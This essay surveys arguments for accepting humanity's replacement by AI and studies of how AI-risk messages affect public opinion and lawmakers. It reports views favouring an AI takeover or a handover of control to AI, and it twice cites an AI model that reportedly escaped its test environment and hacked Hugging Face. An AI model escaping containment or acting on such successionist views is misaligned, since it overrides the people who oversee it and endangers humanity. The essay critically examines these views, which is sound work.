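Moravec describes humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" in a passage reproduced on organism.earth. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that machines would match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, he wasn't worried, because he thought the robots would love us. His optimism therefore depends on the machines sharing our values, which alignment researchers are trying to bring about but don't yet know how to guarantee.

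The economist Robin Hanson thinks future AIs are literally our descendants. In the Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a descendant as a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one helped to cause it, so DNA is only one way of passing on a resemblance. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones.

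Hanson defines "descendants" so broadly that a computer virus has them, and so does a pebble that you kick into other pebbles, but nobody owes those descendants a future. Hanson answers that some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. One of his tests is how little they hurt our other descendants, and an AI that killed our grandchildren would fail it badly.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument:

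1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that we should be pleased, and he grants that some of the possible outcomes are bad. Piotr could accept all four steps of Sutton's argument and still be very worried about the outcome.

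Sutton moves from inevitability to acceptance by asking people to take the universe's point of view. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design, and those minds will be able to design others. He ranks the arrival of designed minds as one of the four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

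Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since we would not happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He added that a Russian in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton answered that the world is pretty bad now, that most people have little control over it anyway, and that nobody is entitled to decide how the whole future goes. He did agree that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which is a significant concession because very few people have agreed to be replaced.

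### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of being a speciesist for wanting to keep humans in charge. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in arguing for better treatment of animals. Max Tegmark, who was at the party where Page and Musk argued, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk has told the story too, but Page doesn't seem to have defended the view in print, so we know it mostly from people who disagree with him.

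The argument behind the accusation is probably something like this:

1. How much a being matters depends on capacities such as the ability to feel, and its species or material is irrelevant.
2. Digital minds could have those capacities at least as fully as we do.
3. Preferring humans simply because they are human is therefore a prejudice, much like racism.
4. So we have no good reason to stop digital minds from taking over.

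Even if a digital mind's interests count as much as a person's, it doesn't follow that people should accept being replaced. Eight billion people have an interest in not dying, and their interests would count just as much. Opponents of racism don't ask one race to make way for another. At most, the argument supports sharing the world with digital minds.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs to be conscious and, because they learn from human data, to have many of our social and moral concepts. He therefore recommends bringing even unaligned AIs into the legal system and giving them some control over the future, as we do with human children.

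Other philosophers reject the comparison with racism. In the essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human agreed with them, Williams thought the right response would be to ask which side that person was on. This answer won't satisfy someone who thinks morality should be impartial between species. But even that person needs a standard for deciding which beings are better, and humans would be choosing that standard.

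### A successor worth stepping aside for

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium and an earlier one in San Francisco, would accept replacement only by what he calls a "worthy successor". The Center for Genetics and Society reports that he means a mind so much wiser and more capable than ours that we would be glad to let it decide how life develops from then on.

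Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries for now. He thinks that if an AI could carry it much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, we should let it. He told the audience in New York that the alternative was to tie all our moral hopes to 23 chromosomes forever.

Faggella thinks a successor has to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He doesn't think today's AI qualifies, and has said that his project is, if anything, a campaign to slow AI down. His views on what to do this year may be closer to PauseAI's than to Meta's.

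Vox objects that value is always value to someone, so a successor can't be more valuable from the standpoint of the cosmos. This is a problem for Faggella's wording, but he could avoid it by saying that the successor's life would be very valuable to the successor.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes a similar case more formally. Shiller argues that if we can give future generations a significantly better world with comparatively little sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. In the fairly near future, we may be able to create artificial beings with any traits we choose, including a strong tendency to be happy. The planet's resources would then do more good supporting them than supporting humans, so Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction.

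This argument for accepting replacement applies only if living people lose little. Killing them would not meet that condition, but having fewer and fewer children might. The argument's weak point is the assumption that we can choose an AI's traits. If AI developers could do that reliably, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

People can want artificial offspring without wanting to disappear. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that much of what we do has more meaning if lives like ours continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide some of that continuity. Parents can want children for the same reason, without hoping that the children will get rid of them.

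### Extinction as no great loss

Some people would not mind human extinction even if nothing better followed. The British philosopher Nick Land, who developed his ideas in the 1990s, comes close to this view. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, describes Land as starting with an attack on human vanity, arguing that everybody dies, that none of our values and ideals will survive, and that the universe doesn't revolve around us. Land thinks capitalism is using humans to build superintelligence and will no longer need them once it has done so.

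The premises about death and the universe are plausible, but they don't show that extinction is no loss, because something can be valuable even though it ends. And if nothing matters from the standpoint of the universe, then the arrival of superintelligence doesn't matter either, so Land has no reason to welcome it.

Other pessimists base their view on suffering. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because a person who is never born avoids all pain and isn't deprived of any pleasure. He thinks it would be better if humanity gradually stopped having children. But his argument doesn't support replacing us with AIs that can feel, because it implies that they too would be better off never existing.

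Remarks on social media are harder to classify. In October 2026 Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people thought he was endorsing replacement, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was terrified. But a parent can call his children his greatest success without wanting to die, and Musk also founded a brain-implant company partly to help people keep up with AI.

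### When is an unaligned AI worth having?

People who work on AI safety have also asked whether an AI successor could be good. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that isn't trying to do what people want would still be morally valuable. He set a demanding test by defining a good successor as an AI he would rather put in control of the world than accept a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

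If a future with an aligned AI is worth 100 points and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90 points on average, so a good successor has to be worth more than 90. An AI with an 80% chance of being as good as an aligned one and a 20% chance of being worthless would be worth only 80, so it would not qualify. If it might also spread through space and wipe out alien life, it would be worth even less.

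Christiano thought some unaligned AIs might be acceptable successors to humanity. His strangest example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation and is then given control of the real world. Its members would be products of evolution and history, much as we are, and he suspected that whether a civilisation is good doesn't depend on the finer details of how it arose. They would be rather like aliens, and he found it plausible that we owe aliens some of the consideration we would want from them.

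But he warned against assuming that whatever AI we build will be like this. People who compare AIs to children could just as well compare them to corporations, and he asked readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit. He also separated two questions that sympathetic people tend to confuse: whether an AI can suffer, which determines how we should treat it, and what it wants, which determines whether we should be happy to see it in charge. Developers will also be able to make AIs that seem very lovable, whatever the AIs want.

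*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply to Christiano, suggests that people undervalue unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that turns everything into paperclips. An AI trained on human writing would probably have more interesting aims. This is a fair criticism of the stereotype, but an AI, like a successful swindler, can understand our moral concepts without caring about them.

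Christiano estimated that a good unaligned successor might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned AI, but he thought further reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90%. He treated such a successor as a fallback in case alignment proved too hard. An aligned AI would give people time to think and still let them choose a successor later, whereas they couldn't reverse a decision to hand over control first.

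Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, looks more closely at the wish for control in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living lovingly among Alaskan grizzly bears until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith wants people to approach AIs with some of Treadwell's gentleness, because AIs may turn out to matter morally, but without forgetting that AIs, like bears, could be dangerous.

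Carlsmith also questions an argument often made by people who share his worries, that a powerful AI whose values differ slightly from ours would create a future worth almost nothing. Other people's values also differ from ours, so the same reasoning seems to give each of us a reason to seize control of the future from everyone else. Carlsmith takes this as a warning against wanting too much control. He looks instead to the habits that already let people with different values live together, such as respecting one another's boundaries and sharing power. By those standards, a violent AI takeover would be wrong because the AI would kill and steal, and we can object to that without objecting to the AI for being different.

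### Which replies answer which argument

Critics of acceptance often reply that a successor might feel nothing. This objection is a serious problem for Moravec, Hanson and Sutton, because an AI could inherit our languages, jokes and mathematics without being conscious. It is weaker against Faggella and Shiller, who both insist that the successor's life be good. But nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness, so Faggella can't tell whether his condition has been met.

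Another reply is that nobody has asked the rest of us. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the machine that makes them obsolete, but never whether anyone should build it. This reply applies whatever the successor is like, since even a wise and blissful AI would wrong people by replacing them against their will. It is weaker against a version of Shiller's plan in which everyone freely decides not to have children, but that plan is unlikely to get far because so many people want children.

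Finally, creating a good successor would require safety work. Developers would have to know the AI's goals, make sure they didn't change, and find out whether it could feel, and they might have only one attempt. Someone who accepts being replaced and stops caring about safety is therefore counting on luck. This argument won't persuade someone who would be equally content with any outcome, but few of the people described here say they would be.

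| Argument | It may feel nothing | Nobody consented | It needs safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs are our descendants (Moravec, Hanson, Sutton) | Strong | Strong, especially against Sutton, who wants change to be voluntary | Strong, since a descendant can have terrible values |
| Preferring humans is a prejudice (Page) | Strong, since only minds that matter can suffer prejudice | Strong, since people's interests count equally | Moderate |
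| A worthy successor should take over (Faggella) | Weak in theory, strong in practice | Strong | Strong, and he largely agrees |
| Artificial beings would have better lives (Shiller) | Weak, since he assumes we can choose their traits | Depends on how humans disappear | Strong |
| Extinction is no great loss (Land) | None | Weak, since he gives no weight to what people want | None |

None of these replies would matter much to people who simply love humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The chimps have lost something that evolving into humans would have preserved, however admirable the llamas are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander likewise feels some reluctance to see humans replaced, even by AIs that are conscious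 individuals and care about art and philosophy. He doubts that merging with AI would let humans avoid being replaced. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but the human no longer adds anything.

### How people judge human extinction

Most people who aren't philosophers think human extinction would be bad, but many don't think it would be uniquely bad. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 183 Americans, 78% said it would be bad. Some of the rest may have been unsure or thinking about the benefits to other species, so they did not necessarily accept extinction.

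Over a thousand British adults then compared losing 80% of humanity with losing everyone, each seeing one of five versions of the question. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought losing the last 20% was worse than losing the first 80%.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | Just under a quarter |
| It kills zebras instead | Just under half |
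| It makes people unable to have children, but kills nobody | Just under half |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | About half |
| It kills people, and survivors would go on to a far better future | About three-quarters |

In the basic version, people seem to have focused on the deaths. When nobody died, more of them noticed that humanity would end. The last row is most relevant to replacement. People minded extinction far more when it meant losing a wonderful future, so they care about how good the future is, not only about whether anyone is killed. This might partly support Faggella's view, but the wonderful future in the experiment belonged to humans, and the researchers didn't ask whether an equally wonderful future for machines would have made up for the loss.

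Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin continued this work in *How Important is the End of Humanity?*, a set of five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. But the typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments for ranking extinction higher did little to change people's minds.

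Joe, who worries more about his rent, would fit in with these participants. They see extinction as one serious problem among several, which is very different from being content with it.

### How many people accept replacement?

Nobody knows why anyone would accept being replaced by AI, because no published survey seems to have asked the public or AI researchers directly whether they would. Their answers would depend heavily on what they were told about the successor. Someone might accept conscious AIs that took over in a thousand years, after the last humans had lived long lives, and reject the same AIs if they took over by force in 2030.

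Related polls suggest that few members of the public would accept being replaced by AI. A large majority of Americans told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control, and those people are unlikely to be happy for AI to take over.

We have only impressions of how common this view is among people who work on AI. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recalled in 2023 that more than 5% of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction argued that it would be morally okay, and that about another 5% thought it would be good. He was relying on memory, and people with unusual views may have been keener to discuss them. At the New York symposium, one speaker wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but Faggella chose the guests, so we can't infer how common the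 view is at those companies. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large part of the AI safety community would prefer a sufficiently good AI successor. If so, these people accept replacement in Faggella's conditional sense, and most of them are spending their careers on making AI safe.

People can also confuse accepting replacement with being willing to let AI make decisions. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humans would and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. The company disputed this. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured a handover, and wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. An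 employee who did favour a handover might want it so that people could survive and live well.

Mowshowitz doubts that AI companies can avoid handing control to AI if they build superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that most of their leaders don't want a handover but have no workable alternative, and that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, people who never accepted AI rule could still bring it about.

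Some people may also accept replacement because it makes their work easier to live with. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who build something they think might kill everyone are under strain and look for a story that relieves it. Usually they tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. Successionism is a rarer story, in which humanity's end would be good. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it wouldn't show that Moravec or Faggella is wrong, because a comforting belief can still be true. But an engineer who accepts replacement for this reason may not find an argument about consciousness very persuasive, and might change his mind sooner if he changed jobs.

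## Which messages about AI risk change minds?

Campaigners mostly write for people who have never heard of the risk, or who have heard of it but have more immediate worries, such as being behind on rent. An engineer who has accepted being replaced is a difficult audience, and few campaigners write for him. Researchers have tested messages about AI on roughly 25,000 people. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

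Suppose Joe reads an article arguing that AI could wipe out humanity.

| What researchers can measure | A typical question | Joe, after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 10%, up from 2% |
| Concern | How worried are you? | A little more than before, but the rent is still due |
| Support for a policy | Should the government test AI before release? | Yes, as he would have said anyway |
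| Intention | Would you sign a petition? | Yes |
| Action | Did he sign it? | No, because his phone rang |

The article changed Joe's belief but not what he did. It also could not have raised his support for testing, because he was already in favour.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

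The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for the number of tests they ran.

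Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, an effect its critics often expect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

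Five headlines give people little exposure to a message. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the result.

A whole article or video may be more persuasive. *Paper Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video, and videos raised awareness more than articles did. But people who answer the same question before and after a warning can easily guess what the researcher expects.

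### The least compelling theme

Trippenbach and colleagues found worse results for extinction messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

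This method is good at ranking messages, because participants can't call all of them compelling. But it can't show whether any message works, since one theme has to come last even if all six are effective. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 readers in 100 to write to a politician, and one about extinction would get 10. If most readers slightly preferred the first, the second could lose nearly every comparison and still be almost as useful. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no control group, and they asked people only to judge the messages, not to act on them.

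Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could write about a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist making somebody doubt what is real. Three better messages about extinction might have moved that theme up the ranking, but probably not to the top, because it came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

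The researchers also looked for people who need less persuading. They surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and sorted them by attitude into twenty groups. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, uses AI avidly, follows the news and protests more than most people do. In the example of the 1,000 voters, the safety rule failed because only 2% of its supporters voted on it. Recruiting people who already act on other issues may raise that figure faster than making everybody slightly more worried.

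### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report attendees' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 attendees whose answers from before and after the event they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

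The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 attendees, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but experts' views also changed little in Field's reading test.

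A random audience would probably respond differently. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they started at 50%, ten times the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Both people who ran the study were on stage, one of them to present his own book. They had no comparison group, and they repeated their questions straight after the event, when some people may have felt they ought to be more worried.

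### Fear, hope and Hugging Face

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read nothing. The other three each read a different article, which either focused on the dangers of AI, emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, or moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave extinction the highest score, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

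Tone had less effect on support for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it most, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. Readers found that article more credible and came away more confident that regulation would work, which probably made up for its being less frightening. Explaining how regulation would work may therefore win campaigners as much support as saying more about how AI could kill everyone.

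Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, adds that because the study used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

Evidence may matter more than tone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a script. In July 2026 the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

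For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had sounded like conjecture in July, but the August groups found it plausible. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people struggle with a threat when they know of no precedent, because hearing of even a small precedent made the threat easier to believe.

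The comparison is rough because Engagious gives no figures for the effect and the two scripts differed in other ways. For instance, the August script included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and left out the earlier claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves. But the result fits what happened in September, when warnings from AI company insiders reached an enormous audience and general attitudes to AI barely changed.

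### 43% would sign and 3% did

The best evidence that people can hold an opinion about AI without acting on it concerns jobs rather than extinction. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and the rest read nothing.

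Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on how many people were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points, perhaps because they left readers less sure that anything was wrong.

Participants could then follow a link to a real petition on Change.org. About 43% had said they would sign one, but about 3% did. Some people may have meant what they said but not wanted to put their names on a public website.

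The change in opinion didn't last either. When 2,991 people took a second survey about two months later, their views on policy no longer depended on which statement they had read. Between the surveys, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, so other news may have outweighed the effect. Nobody seems to have followed readers of an extinction message for as long, so we don't know whether the Harvard audience still gave 70% by the summer.

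Stirring stronger emotions may not make people act on their opinions. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a climate experiment in which participants read AI-written letters in the voice of either a future child or a stranger from the future. The letters stirred participants' emotions but did not make them more ready to act, and the child's letters worked no better than the stranger's.

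### Letters, a book and a film

Campaigners have seldom measured the effect of their biggest efforts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

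Many people agree with the CAIS statement on AI when polled. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed, and YouGov found that 70% of 1,001 voters did in July 2023. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Among the Americans who disagreed, many thought other threats were more pressing, and nearly a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. But none of these polls shows that the statement changed anyone's mind, because nobody asked respondents for their views before showing it to them.

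Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the pause letter and the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But people can take in a warning without searching for it. Otto's count of people who name AI unprompted did rise between December 2022 and April 2023. Both the pause letter and the first months of ChatGPT fall within that period, so nobody can say which caused the rise.

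There is even less evidence about the effects of later efforts. No before-and-after poll seems to exist for the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. The closest evidence for the book is the Harvard survey, which tested the effect of an evening with one of the book's authors.

Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026), a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher, a father-to-be trying to understand AI, calls himself an "apocaloptimist", which according to Hop Film's *The AI Doc* (2026) means somebody who thinks we are racing towards the worst outcome but could still sort ourselves out. This message is close to Johanna's mixed article and gives the audience a reason not to despair, but less guidance on what to do. A reviewer for Big Picture Big Sound thought the film's main call to action was to get the government involved,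 which would not tell Joe whom to write to or what to ask for.

### Briefing lawmakers

Campaigners have kept better records of their meetings with politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's work for ControlAI in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. She asked lawmakers to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

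She showed an early version to several lawmakers and their staff, who all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers have since done so. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counts 125 by 5 May 2026 and calculates that about 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

The staff were clearly wrong, but this doesn't show that the word helped. ControlAI had no version without it for comparison. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more interested than those who don't. The statement also reports what other people have said about extinction, so a lawmaker who doubts the risk but wants regulation could sign it in good conscience.

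lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it one of the fastest. Some of that depends on whom one counts. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster and roughly half of those were in the House of Lords, which leaves fewer than 50 MPs in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve. But it had a famous cause and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, while ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject few MPs had heard of. lgonza also belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and says so.

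Emails from constituents produced far fewer signatures than meetings did. ControlAI's supporters in Britain sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures, or one for every thousand to two thousand emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the problem harder for MPs to ignore. She found that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supportive MPs began introducing her to colleagues and further signatures came more easily, much as Granovetter's threshold model would predict.

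One lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now suggests practical steps much earlier in the conversation. Some lawmakers have taken them. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, though the House of Commons had not considered it by May.

The campaign has since spread. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading a push to have AI formally recognised as a national security threat.

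### Say "extinction", or start with jobs?

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously but don't think campaigners should lead with it. They argue that good laws need public pressure, and that few people will push for laws over something as abstract as extinction, but many more will over jobs and children. They expect this pressure to produce rules that also reduce the risk of extinction.

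Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for being blunt:

1. People notice when someone argues about one thing while worrying about another, and they stop trusting that person.
2. Hiding the worry is unnecessary, because frank talk about superintelligence goes down better than talk about deepfakes.
3. Rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence.
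4. There may be no time to ease people into the subject over many years.

The third reason is the strongest objection to starting with jobs. For example, a tax on replacing workers might protect many of them without affecting a company that uses AI to build better AI in its own data centre.

Soares's evidence for the second reason is mostly anecdotal. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also asked about seven national security professionals for comments on his book before it came out, and five praised it strongly. But he acknowledges that most elected officials and most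 people working in AI declined to comment.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend had helped draft it, and Soares had advised stating explicitly that AI could cause extinction. The bill passed in a weakened form, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that politicians who opposed AI regulation talked about China and about protecting big companies from competition. He concluded that they had never understood what the bill was for, and that nobody who feared extinction would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

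One reader of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* objected in the comments that speakers shouldn't treat a contested belief as obvious, because listeners may think the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should take their listeners' beliefs into account, and said that by courage he meant stating the real problem plainly, which anyone can do politely.

Another commenter worried that people automatically dismiss appeals to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares also dislikes those appeals, and thinks that people who consider the danger substantial should say so. His advice is harder to use for someone who puts the chance at 1%. That person can't claim that AI is anyone's most likely cause of death, and may only be able to argue that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention.

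Campaigners can combine the two approaches. Engagious recommends talking first about jobs, data centres and children, then about Hugging Face, then about catastrophe, and finally about new rules. A campaigner who follows that order still says what she fears, so Soares would have little reason to call her dishonest.

How much a campaigner needs to say about extinction depends on the policy she wants. Engagious' participants supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for safety tests could therefore succeed without mentioning extinction. The six measures did not include a halt to superintelligence, which would mean giving up whatever benefits it might bring. Few people would accept that just to protect jobs and prevent deepfakes, so MIRI, which wants a halt, probably has to be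 frank about extinction.

### Do the warnings mislead people?

Some critics think campaigners shouldn't send these messages at all. In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* reports, and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. A critic writing in Undark saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that forms hostile intentions or defeats every attempt to contain it. The critic also asked why the people who profit from AI were leading the warnings, and suggested that it is easier for them to warn about a hypothetical danger than to deal with present harms.

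Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on hostile intentions. The point about containment is also weaker since the attack on Hugging Face, although that was a long way from escaping all control. The companies' motives may be a reason to distrust a warning from Altman, but they don't apply to Soares, who wants to stop the companies from building superintelligence.

A message can also change people's minds and leave them further from the truth. The Harvard audience's median estimate after the event was 70%, while the AI researchers' median was 5%. Some of the difference arose because the audience had to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. But if the researchers are roughly right, the audience's estimates were already far too high, and the event raised them slightly. Soares would say that the researchers are wrong. The survey can't settle who is right, because it measured only how much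 the audience's estimates changed.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps, one of which is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't mean anyone had stopped working on present harms.

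Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction distracts individual readers from harms such as biased software, but they provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how to divide them between the two problems, even if the public worries about both.

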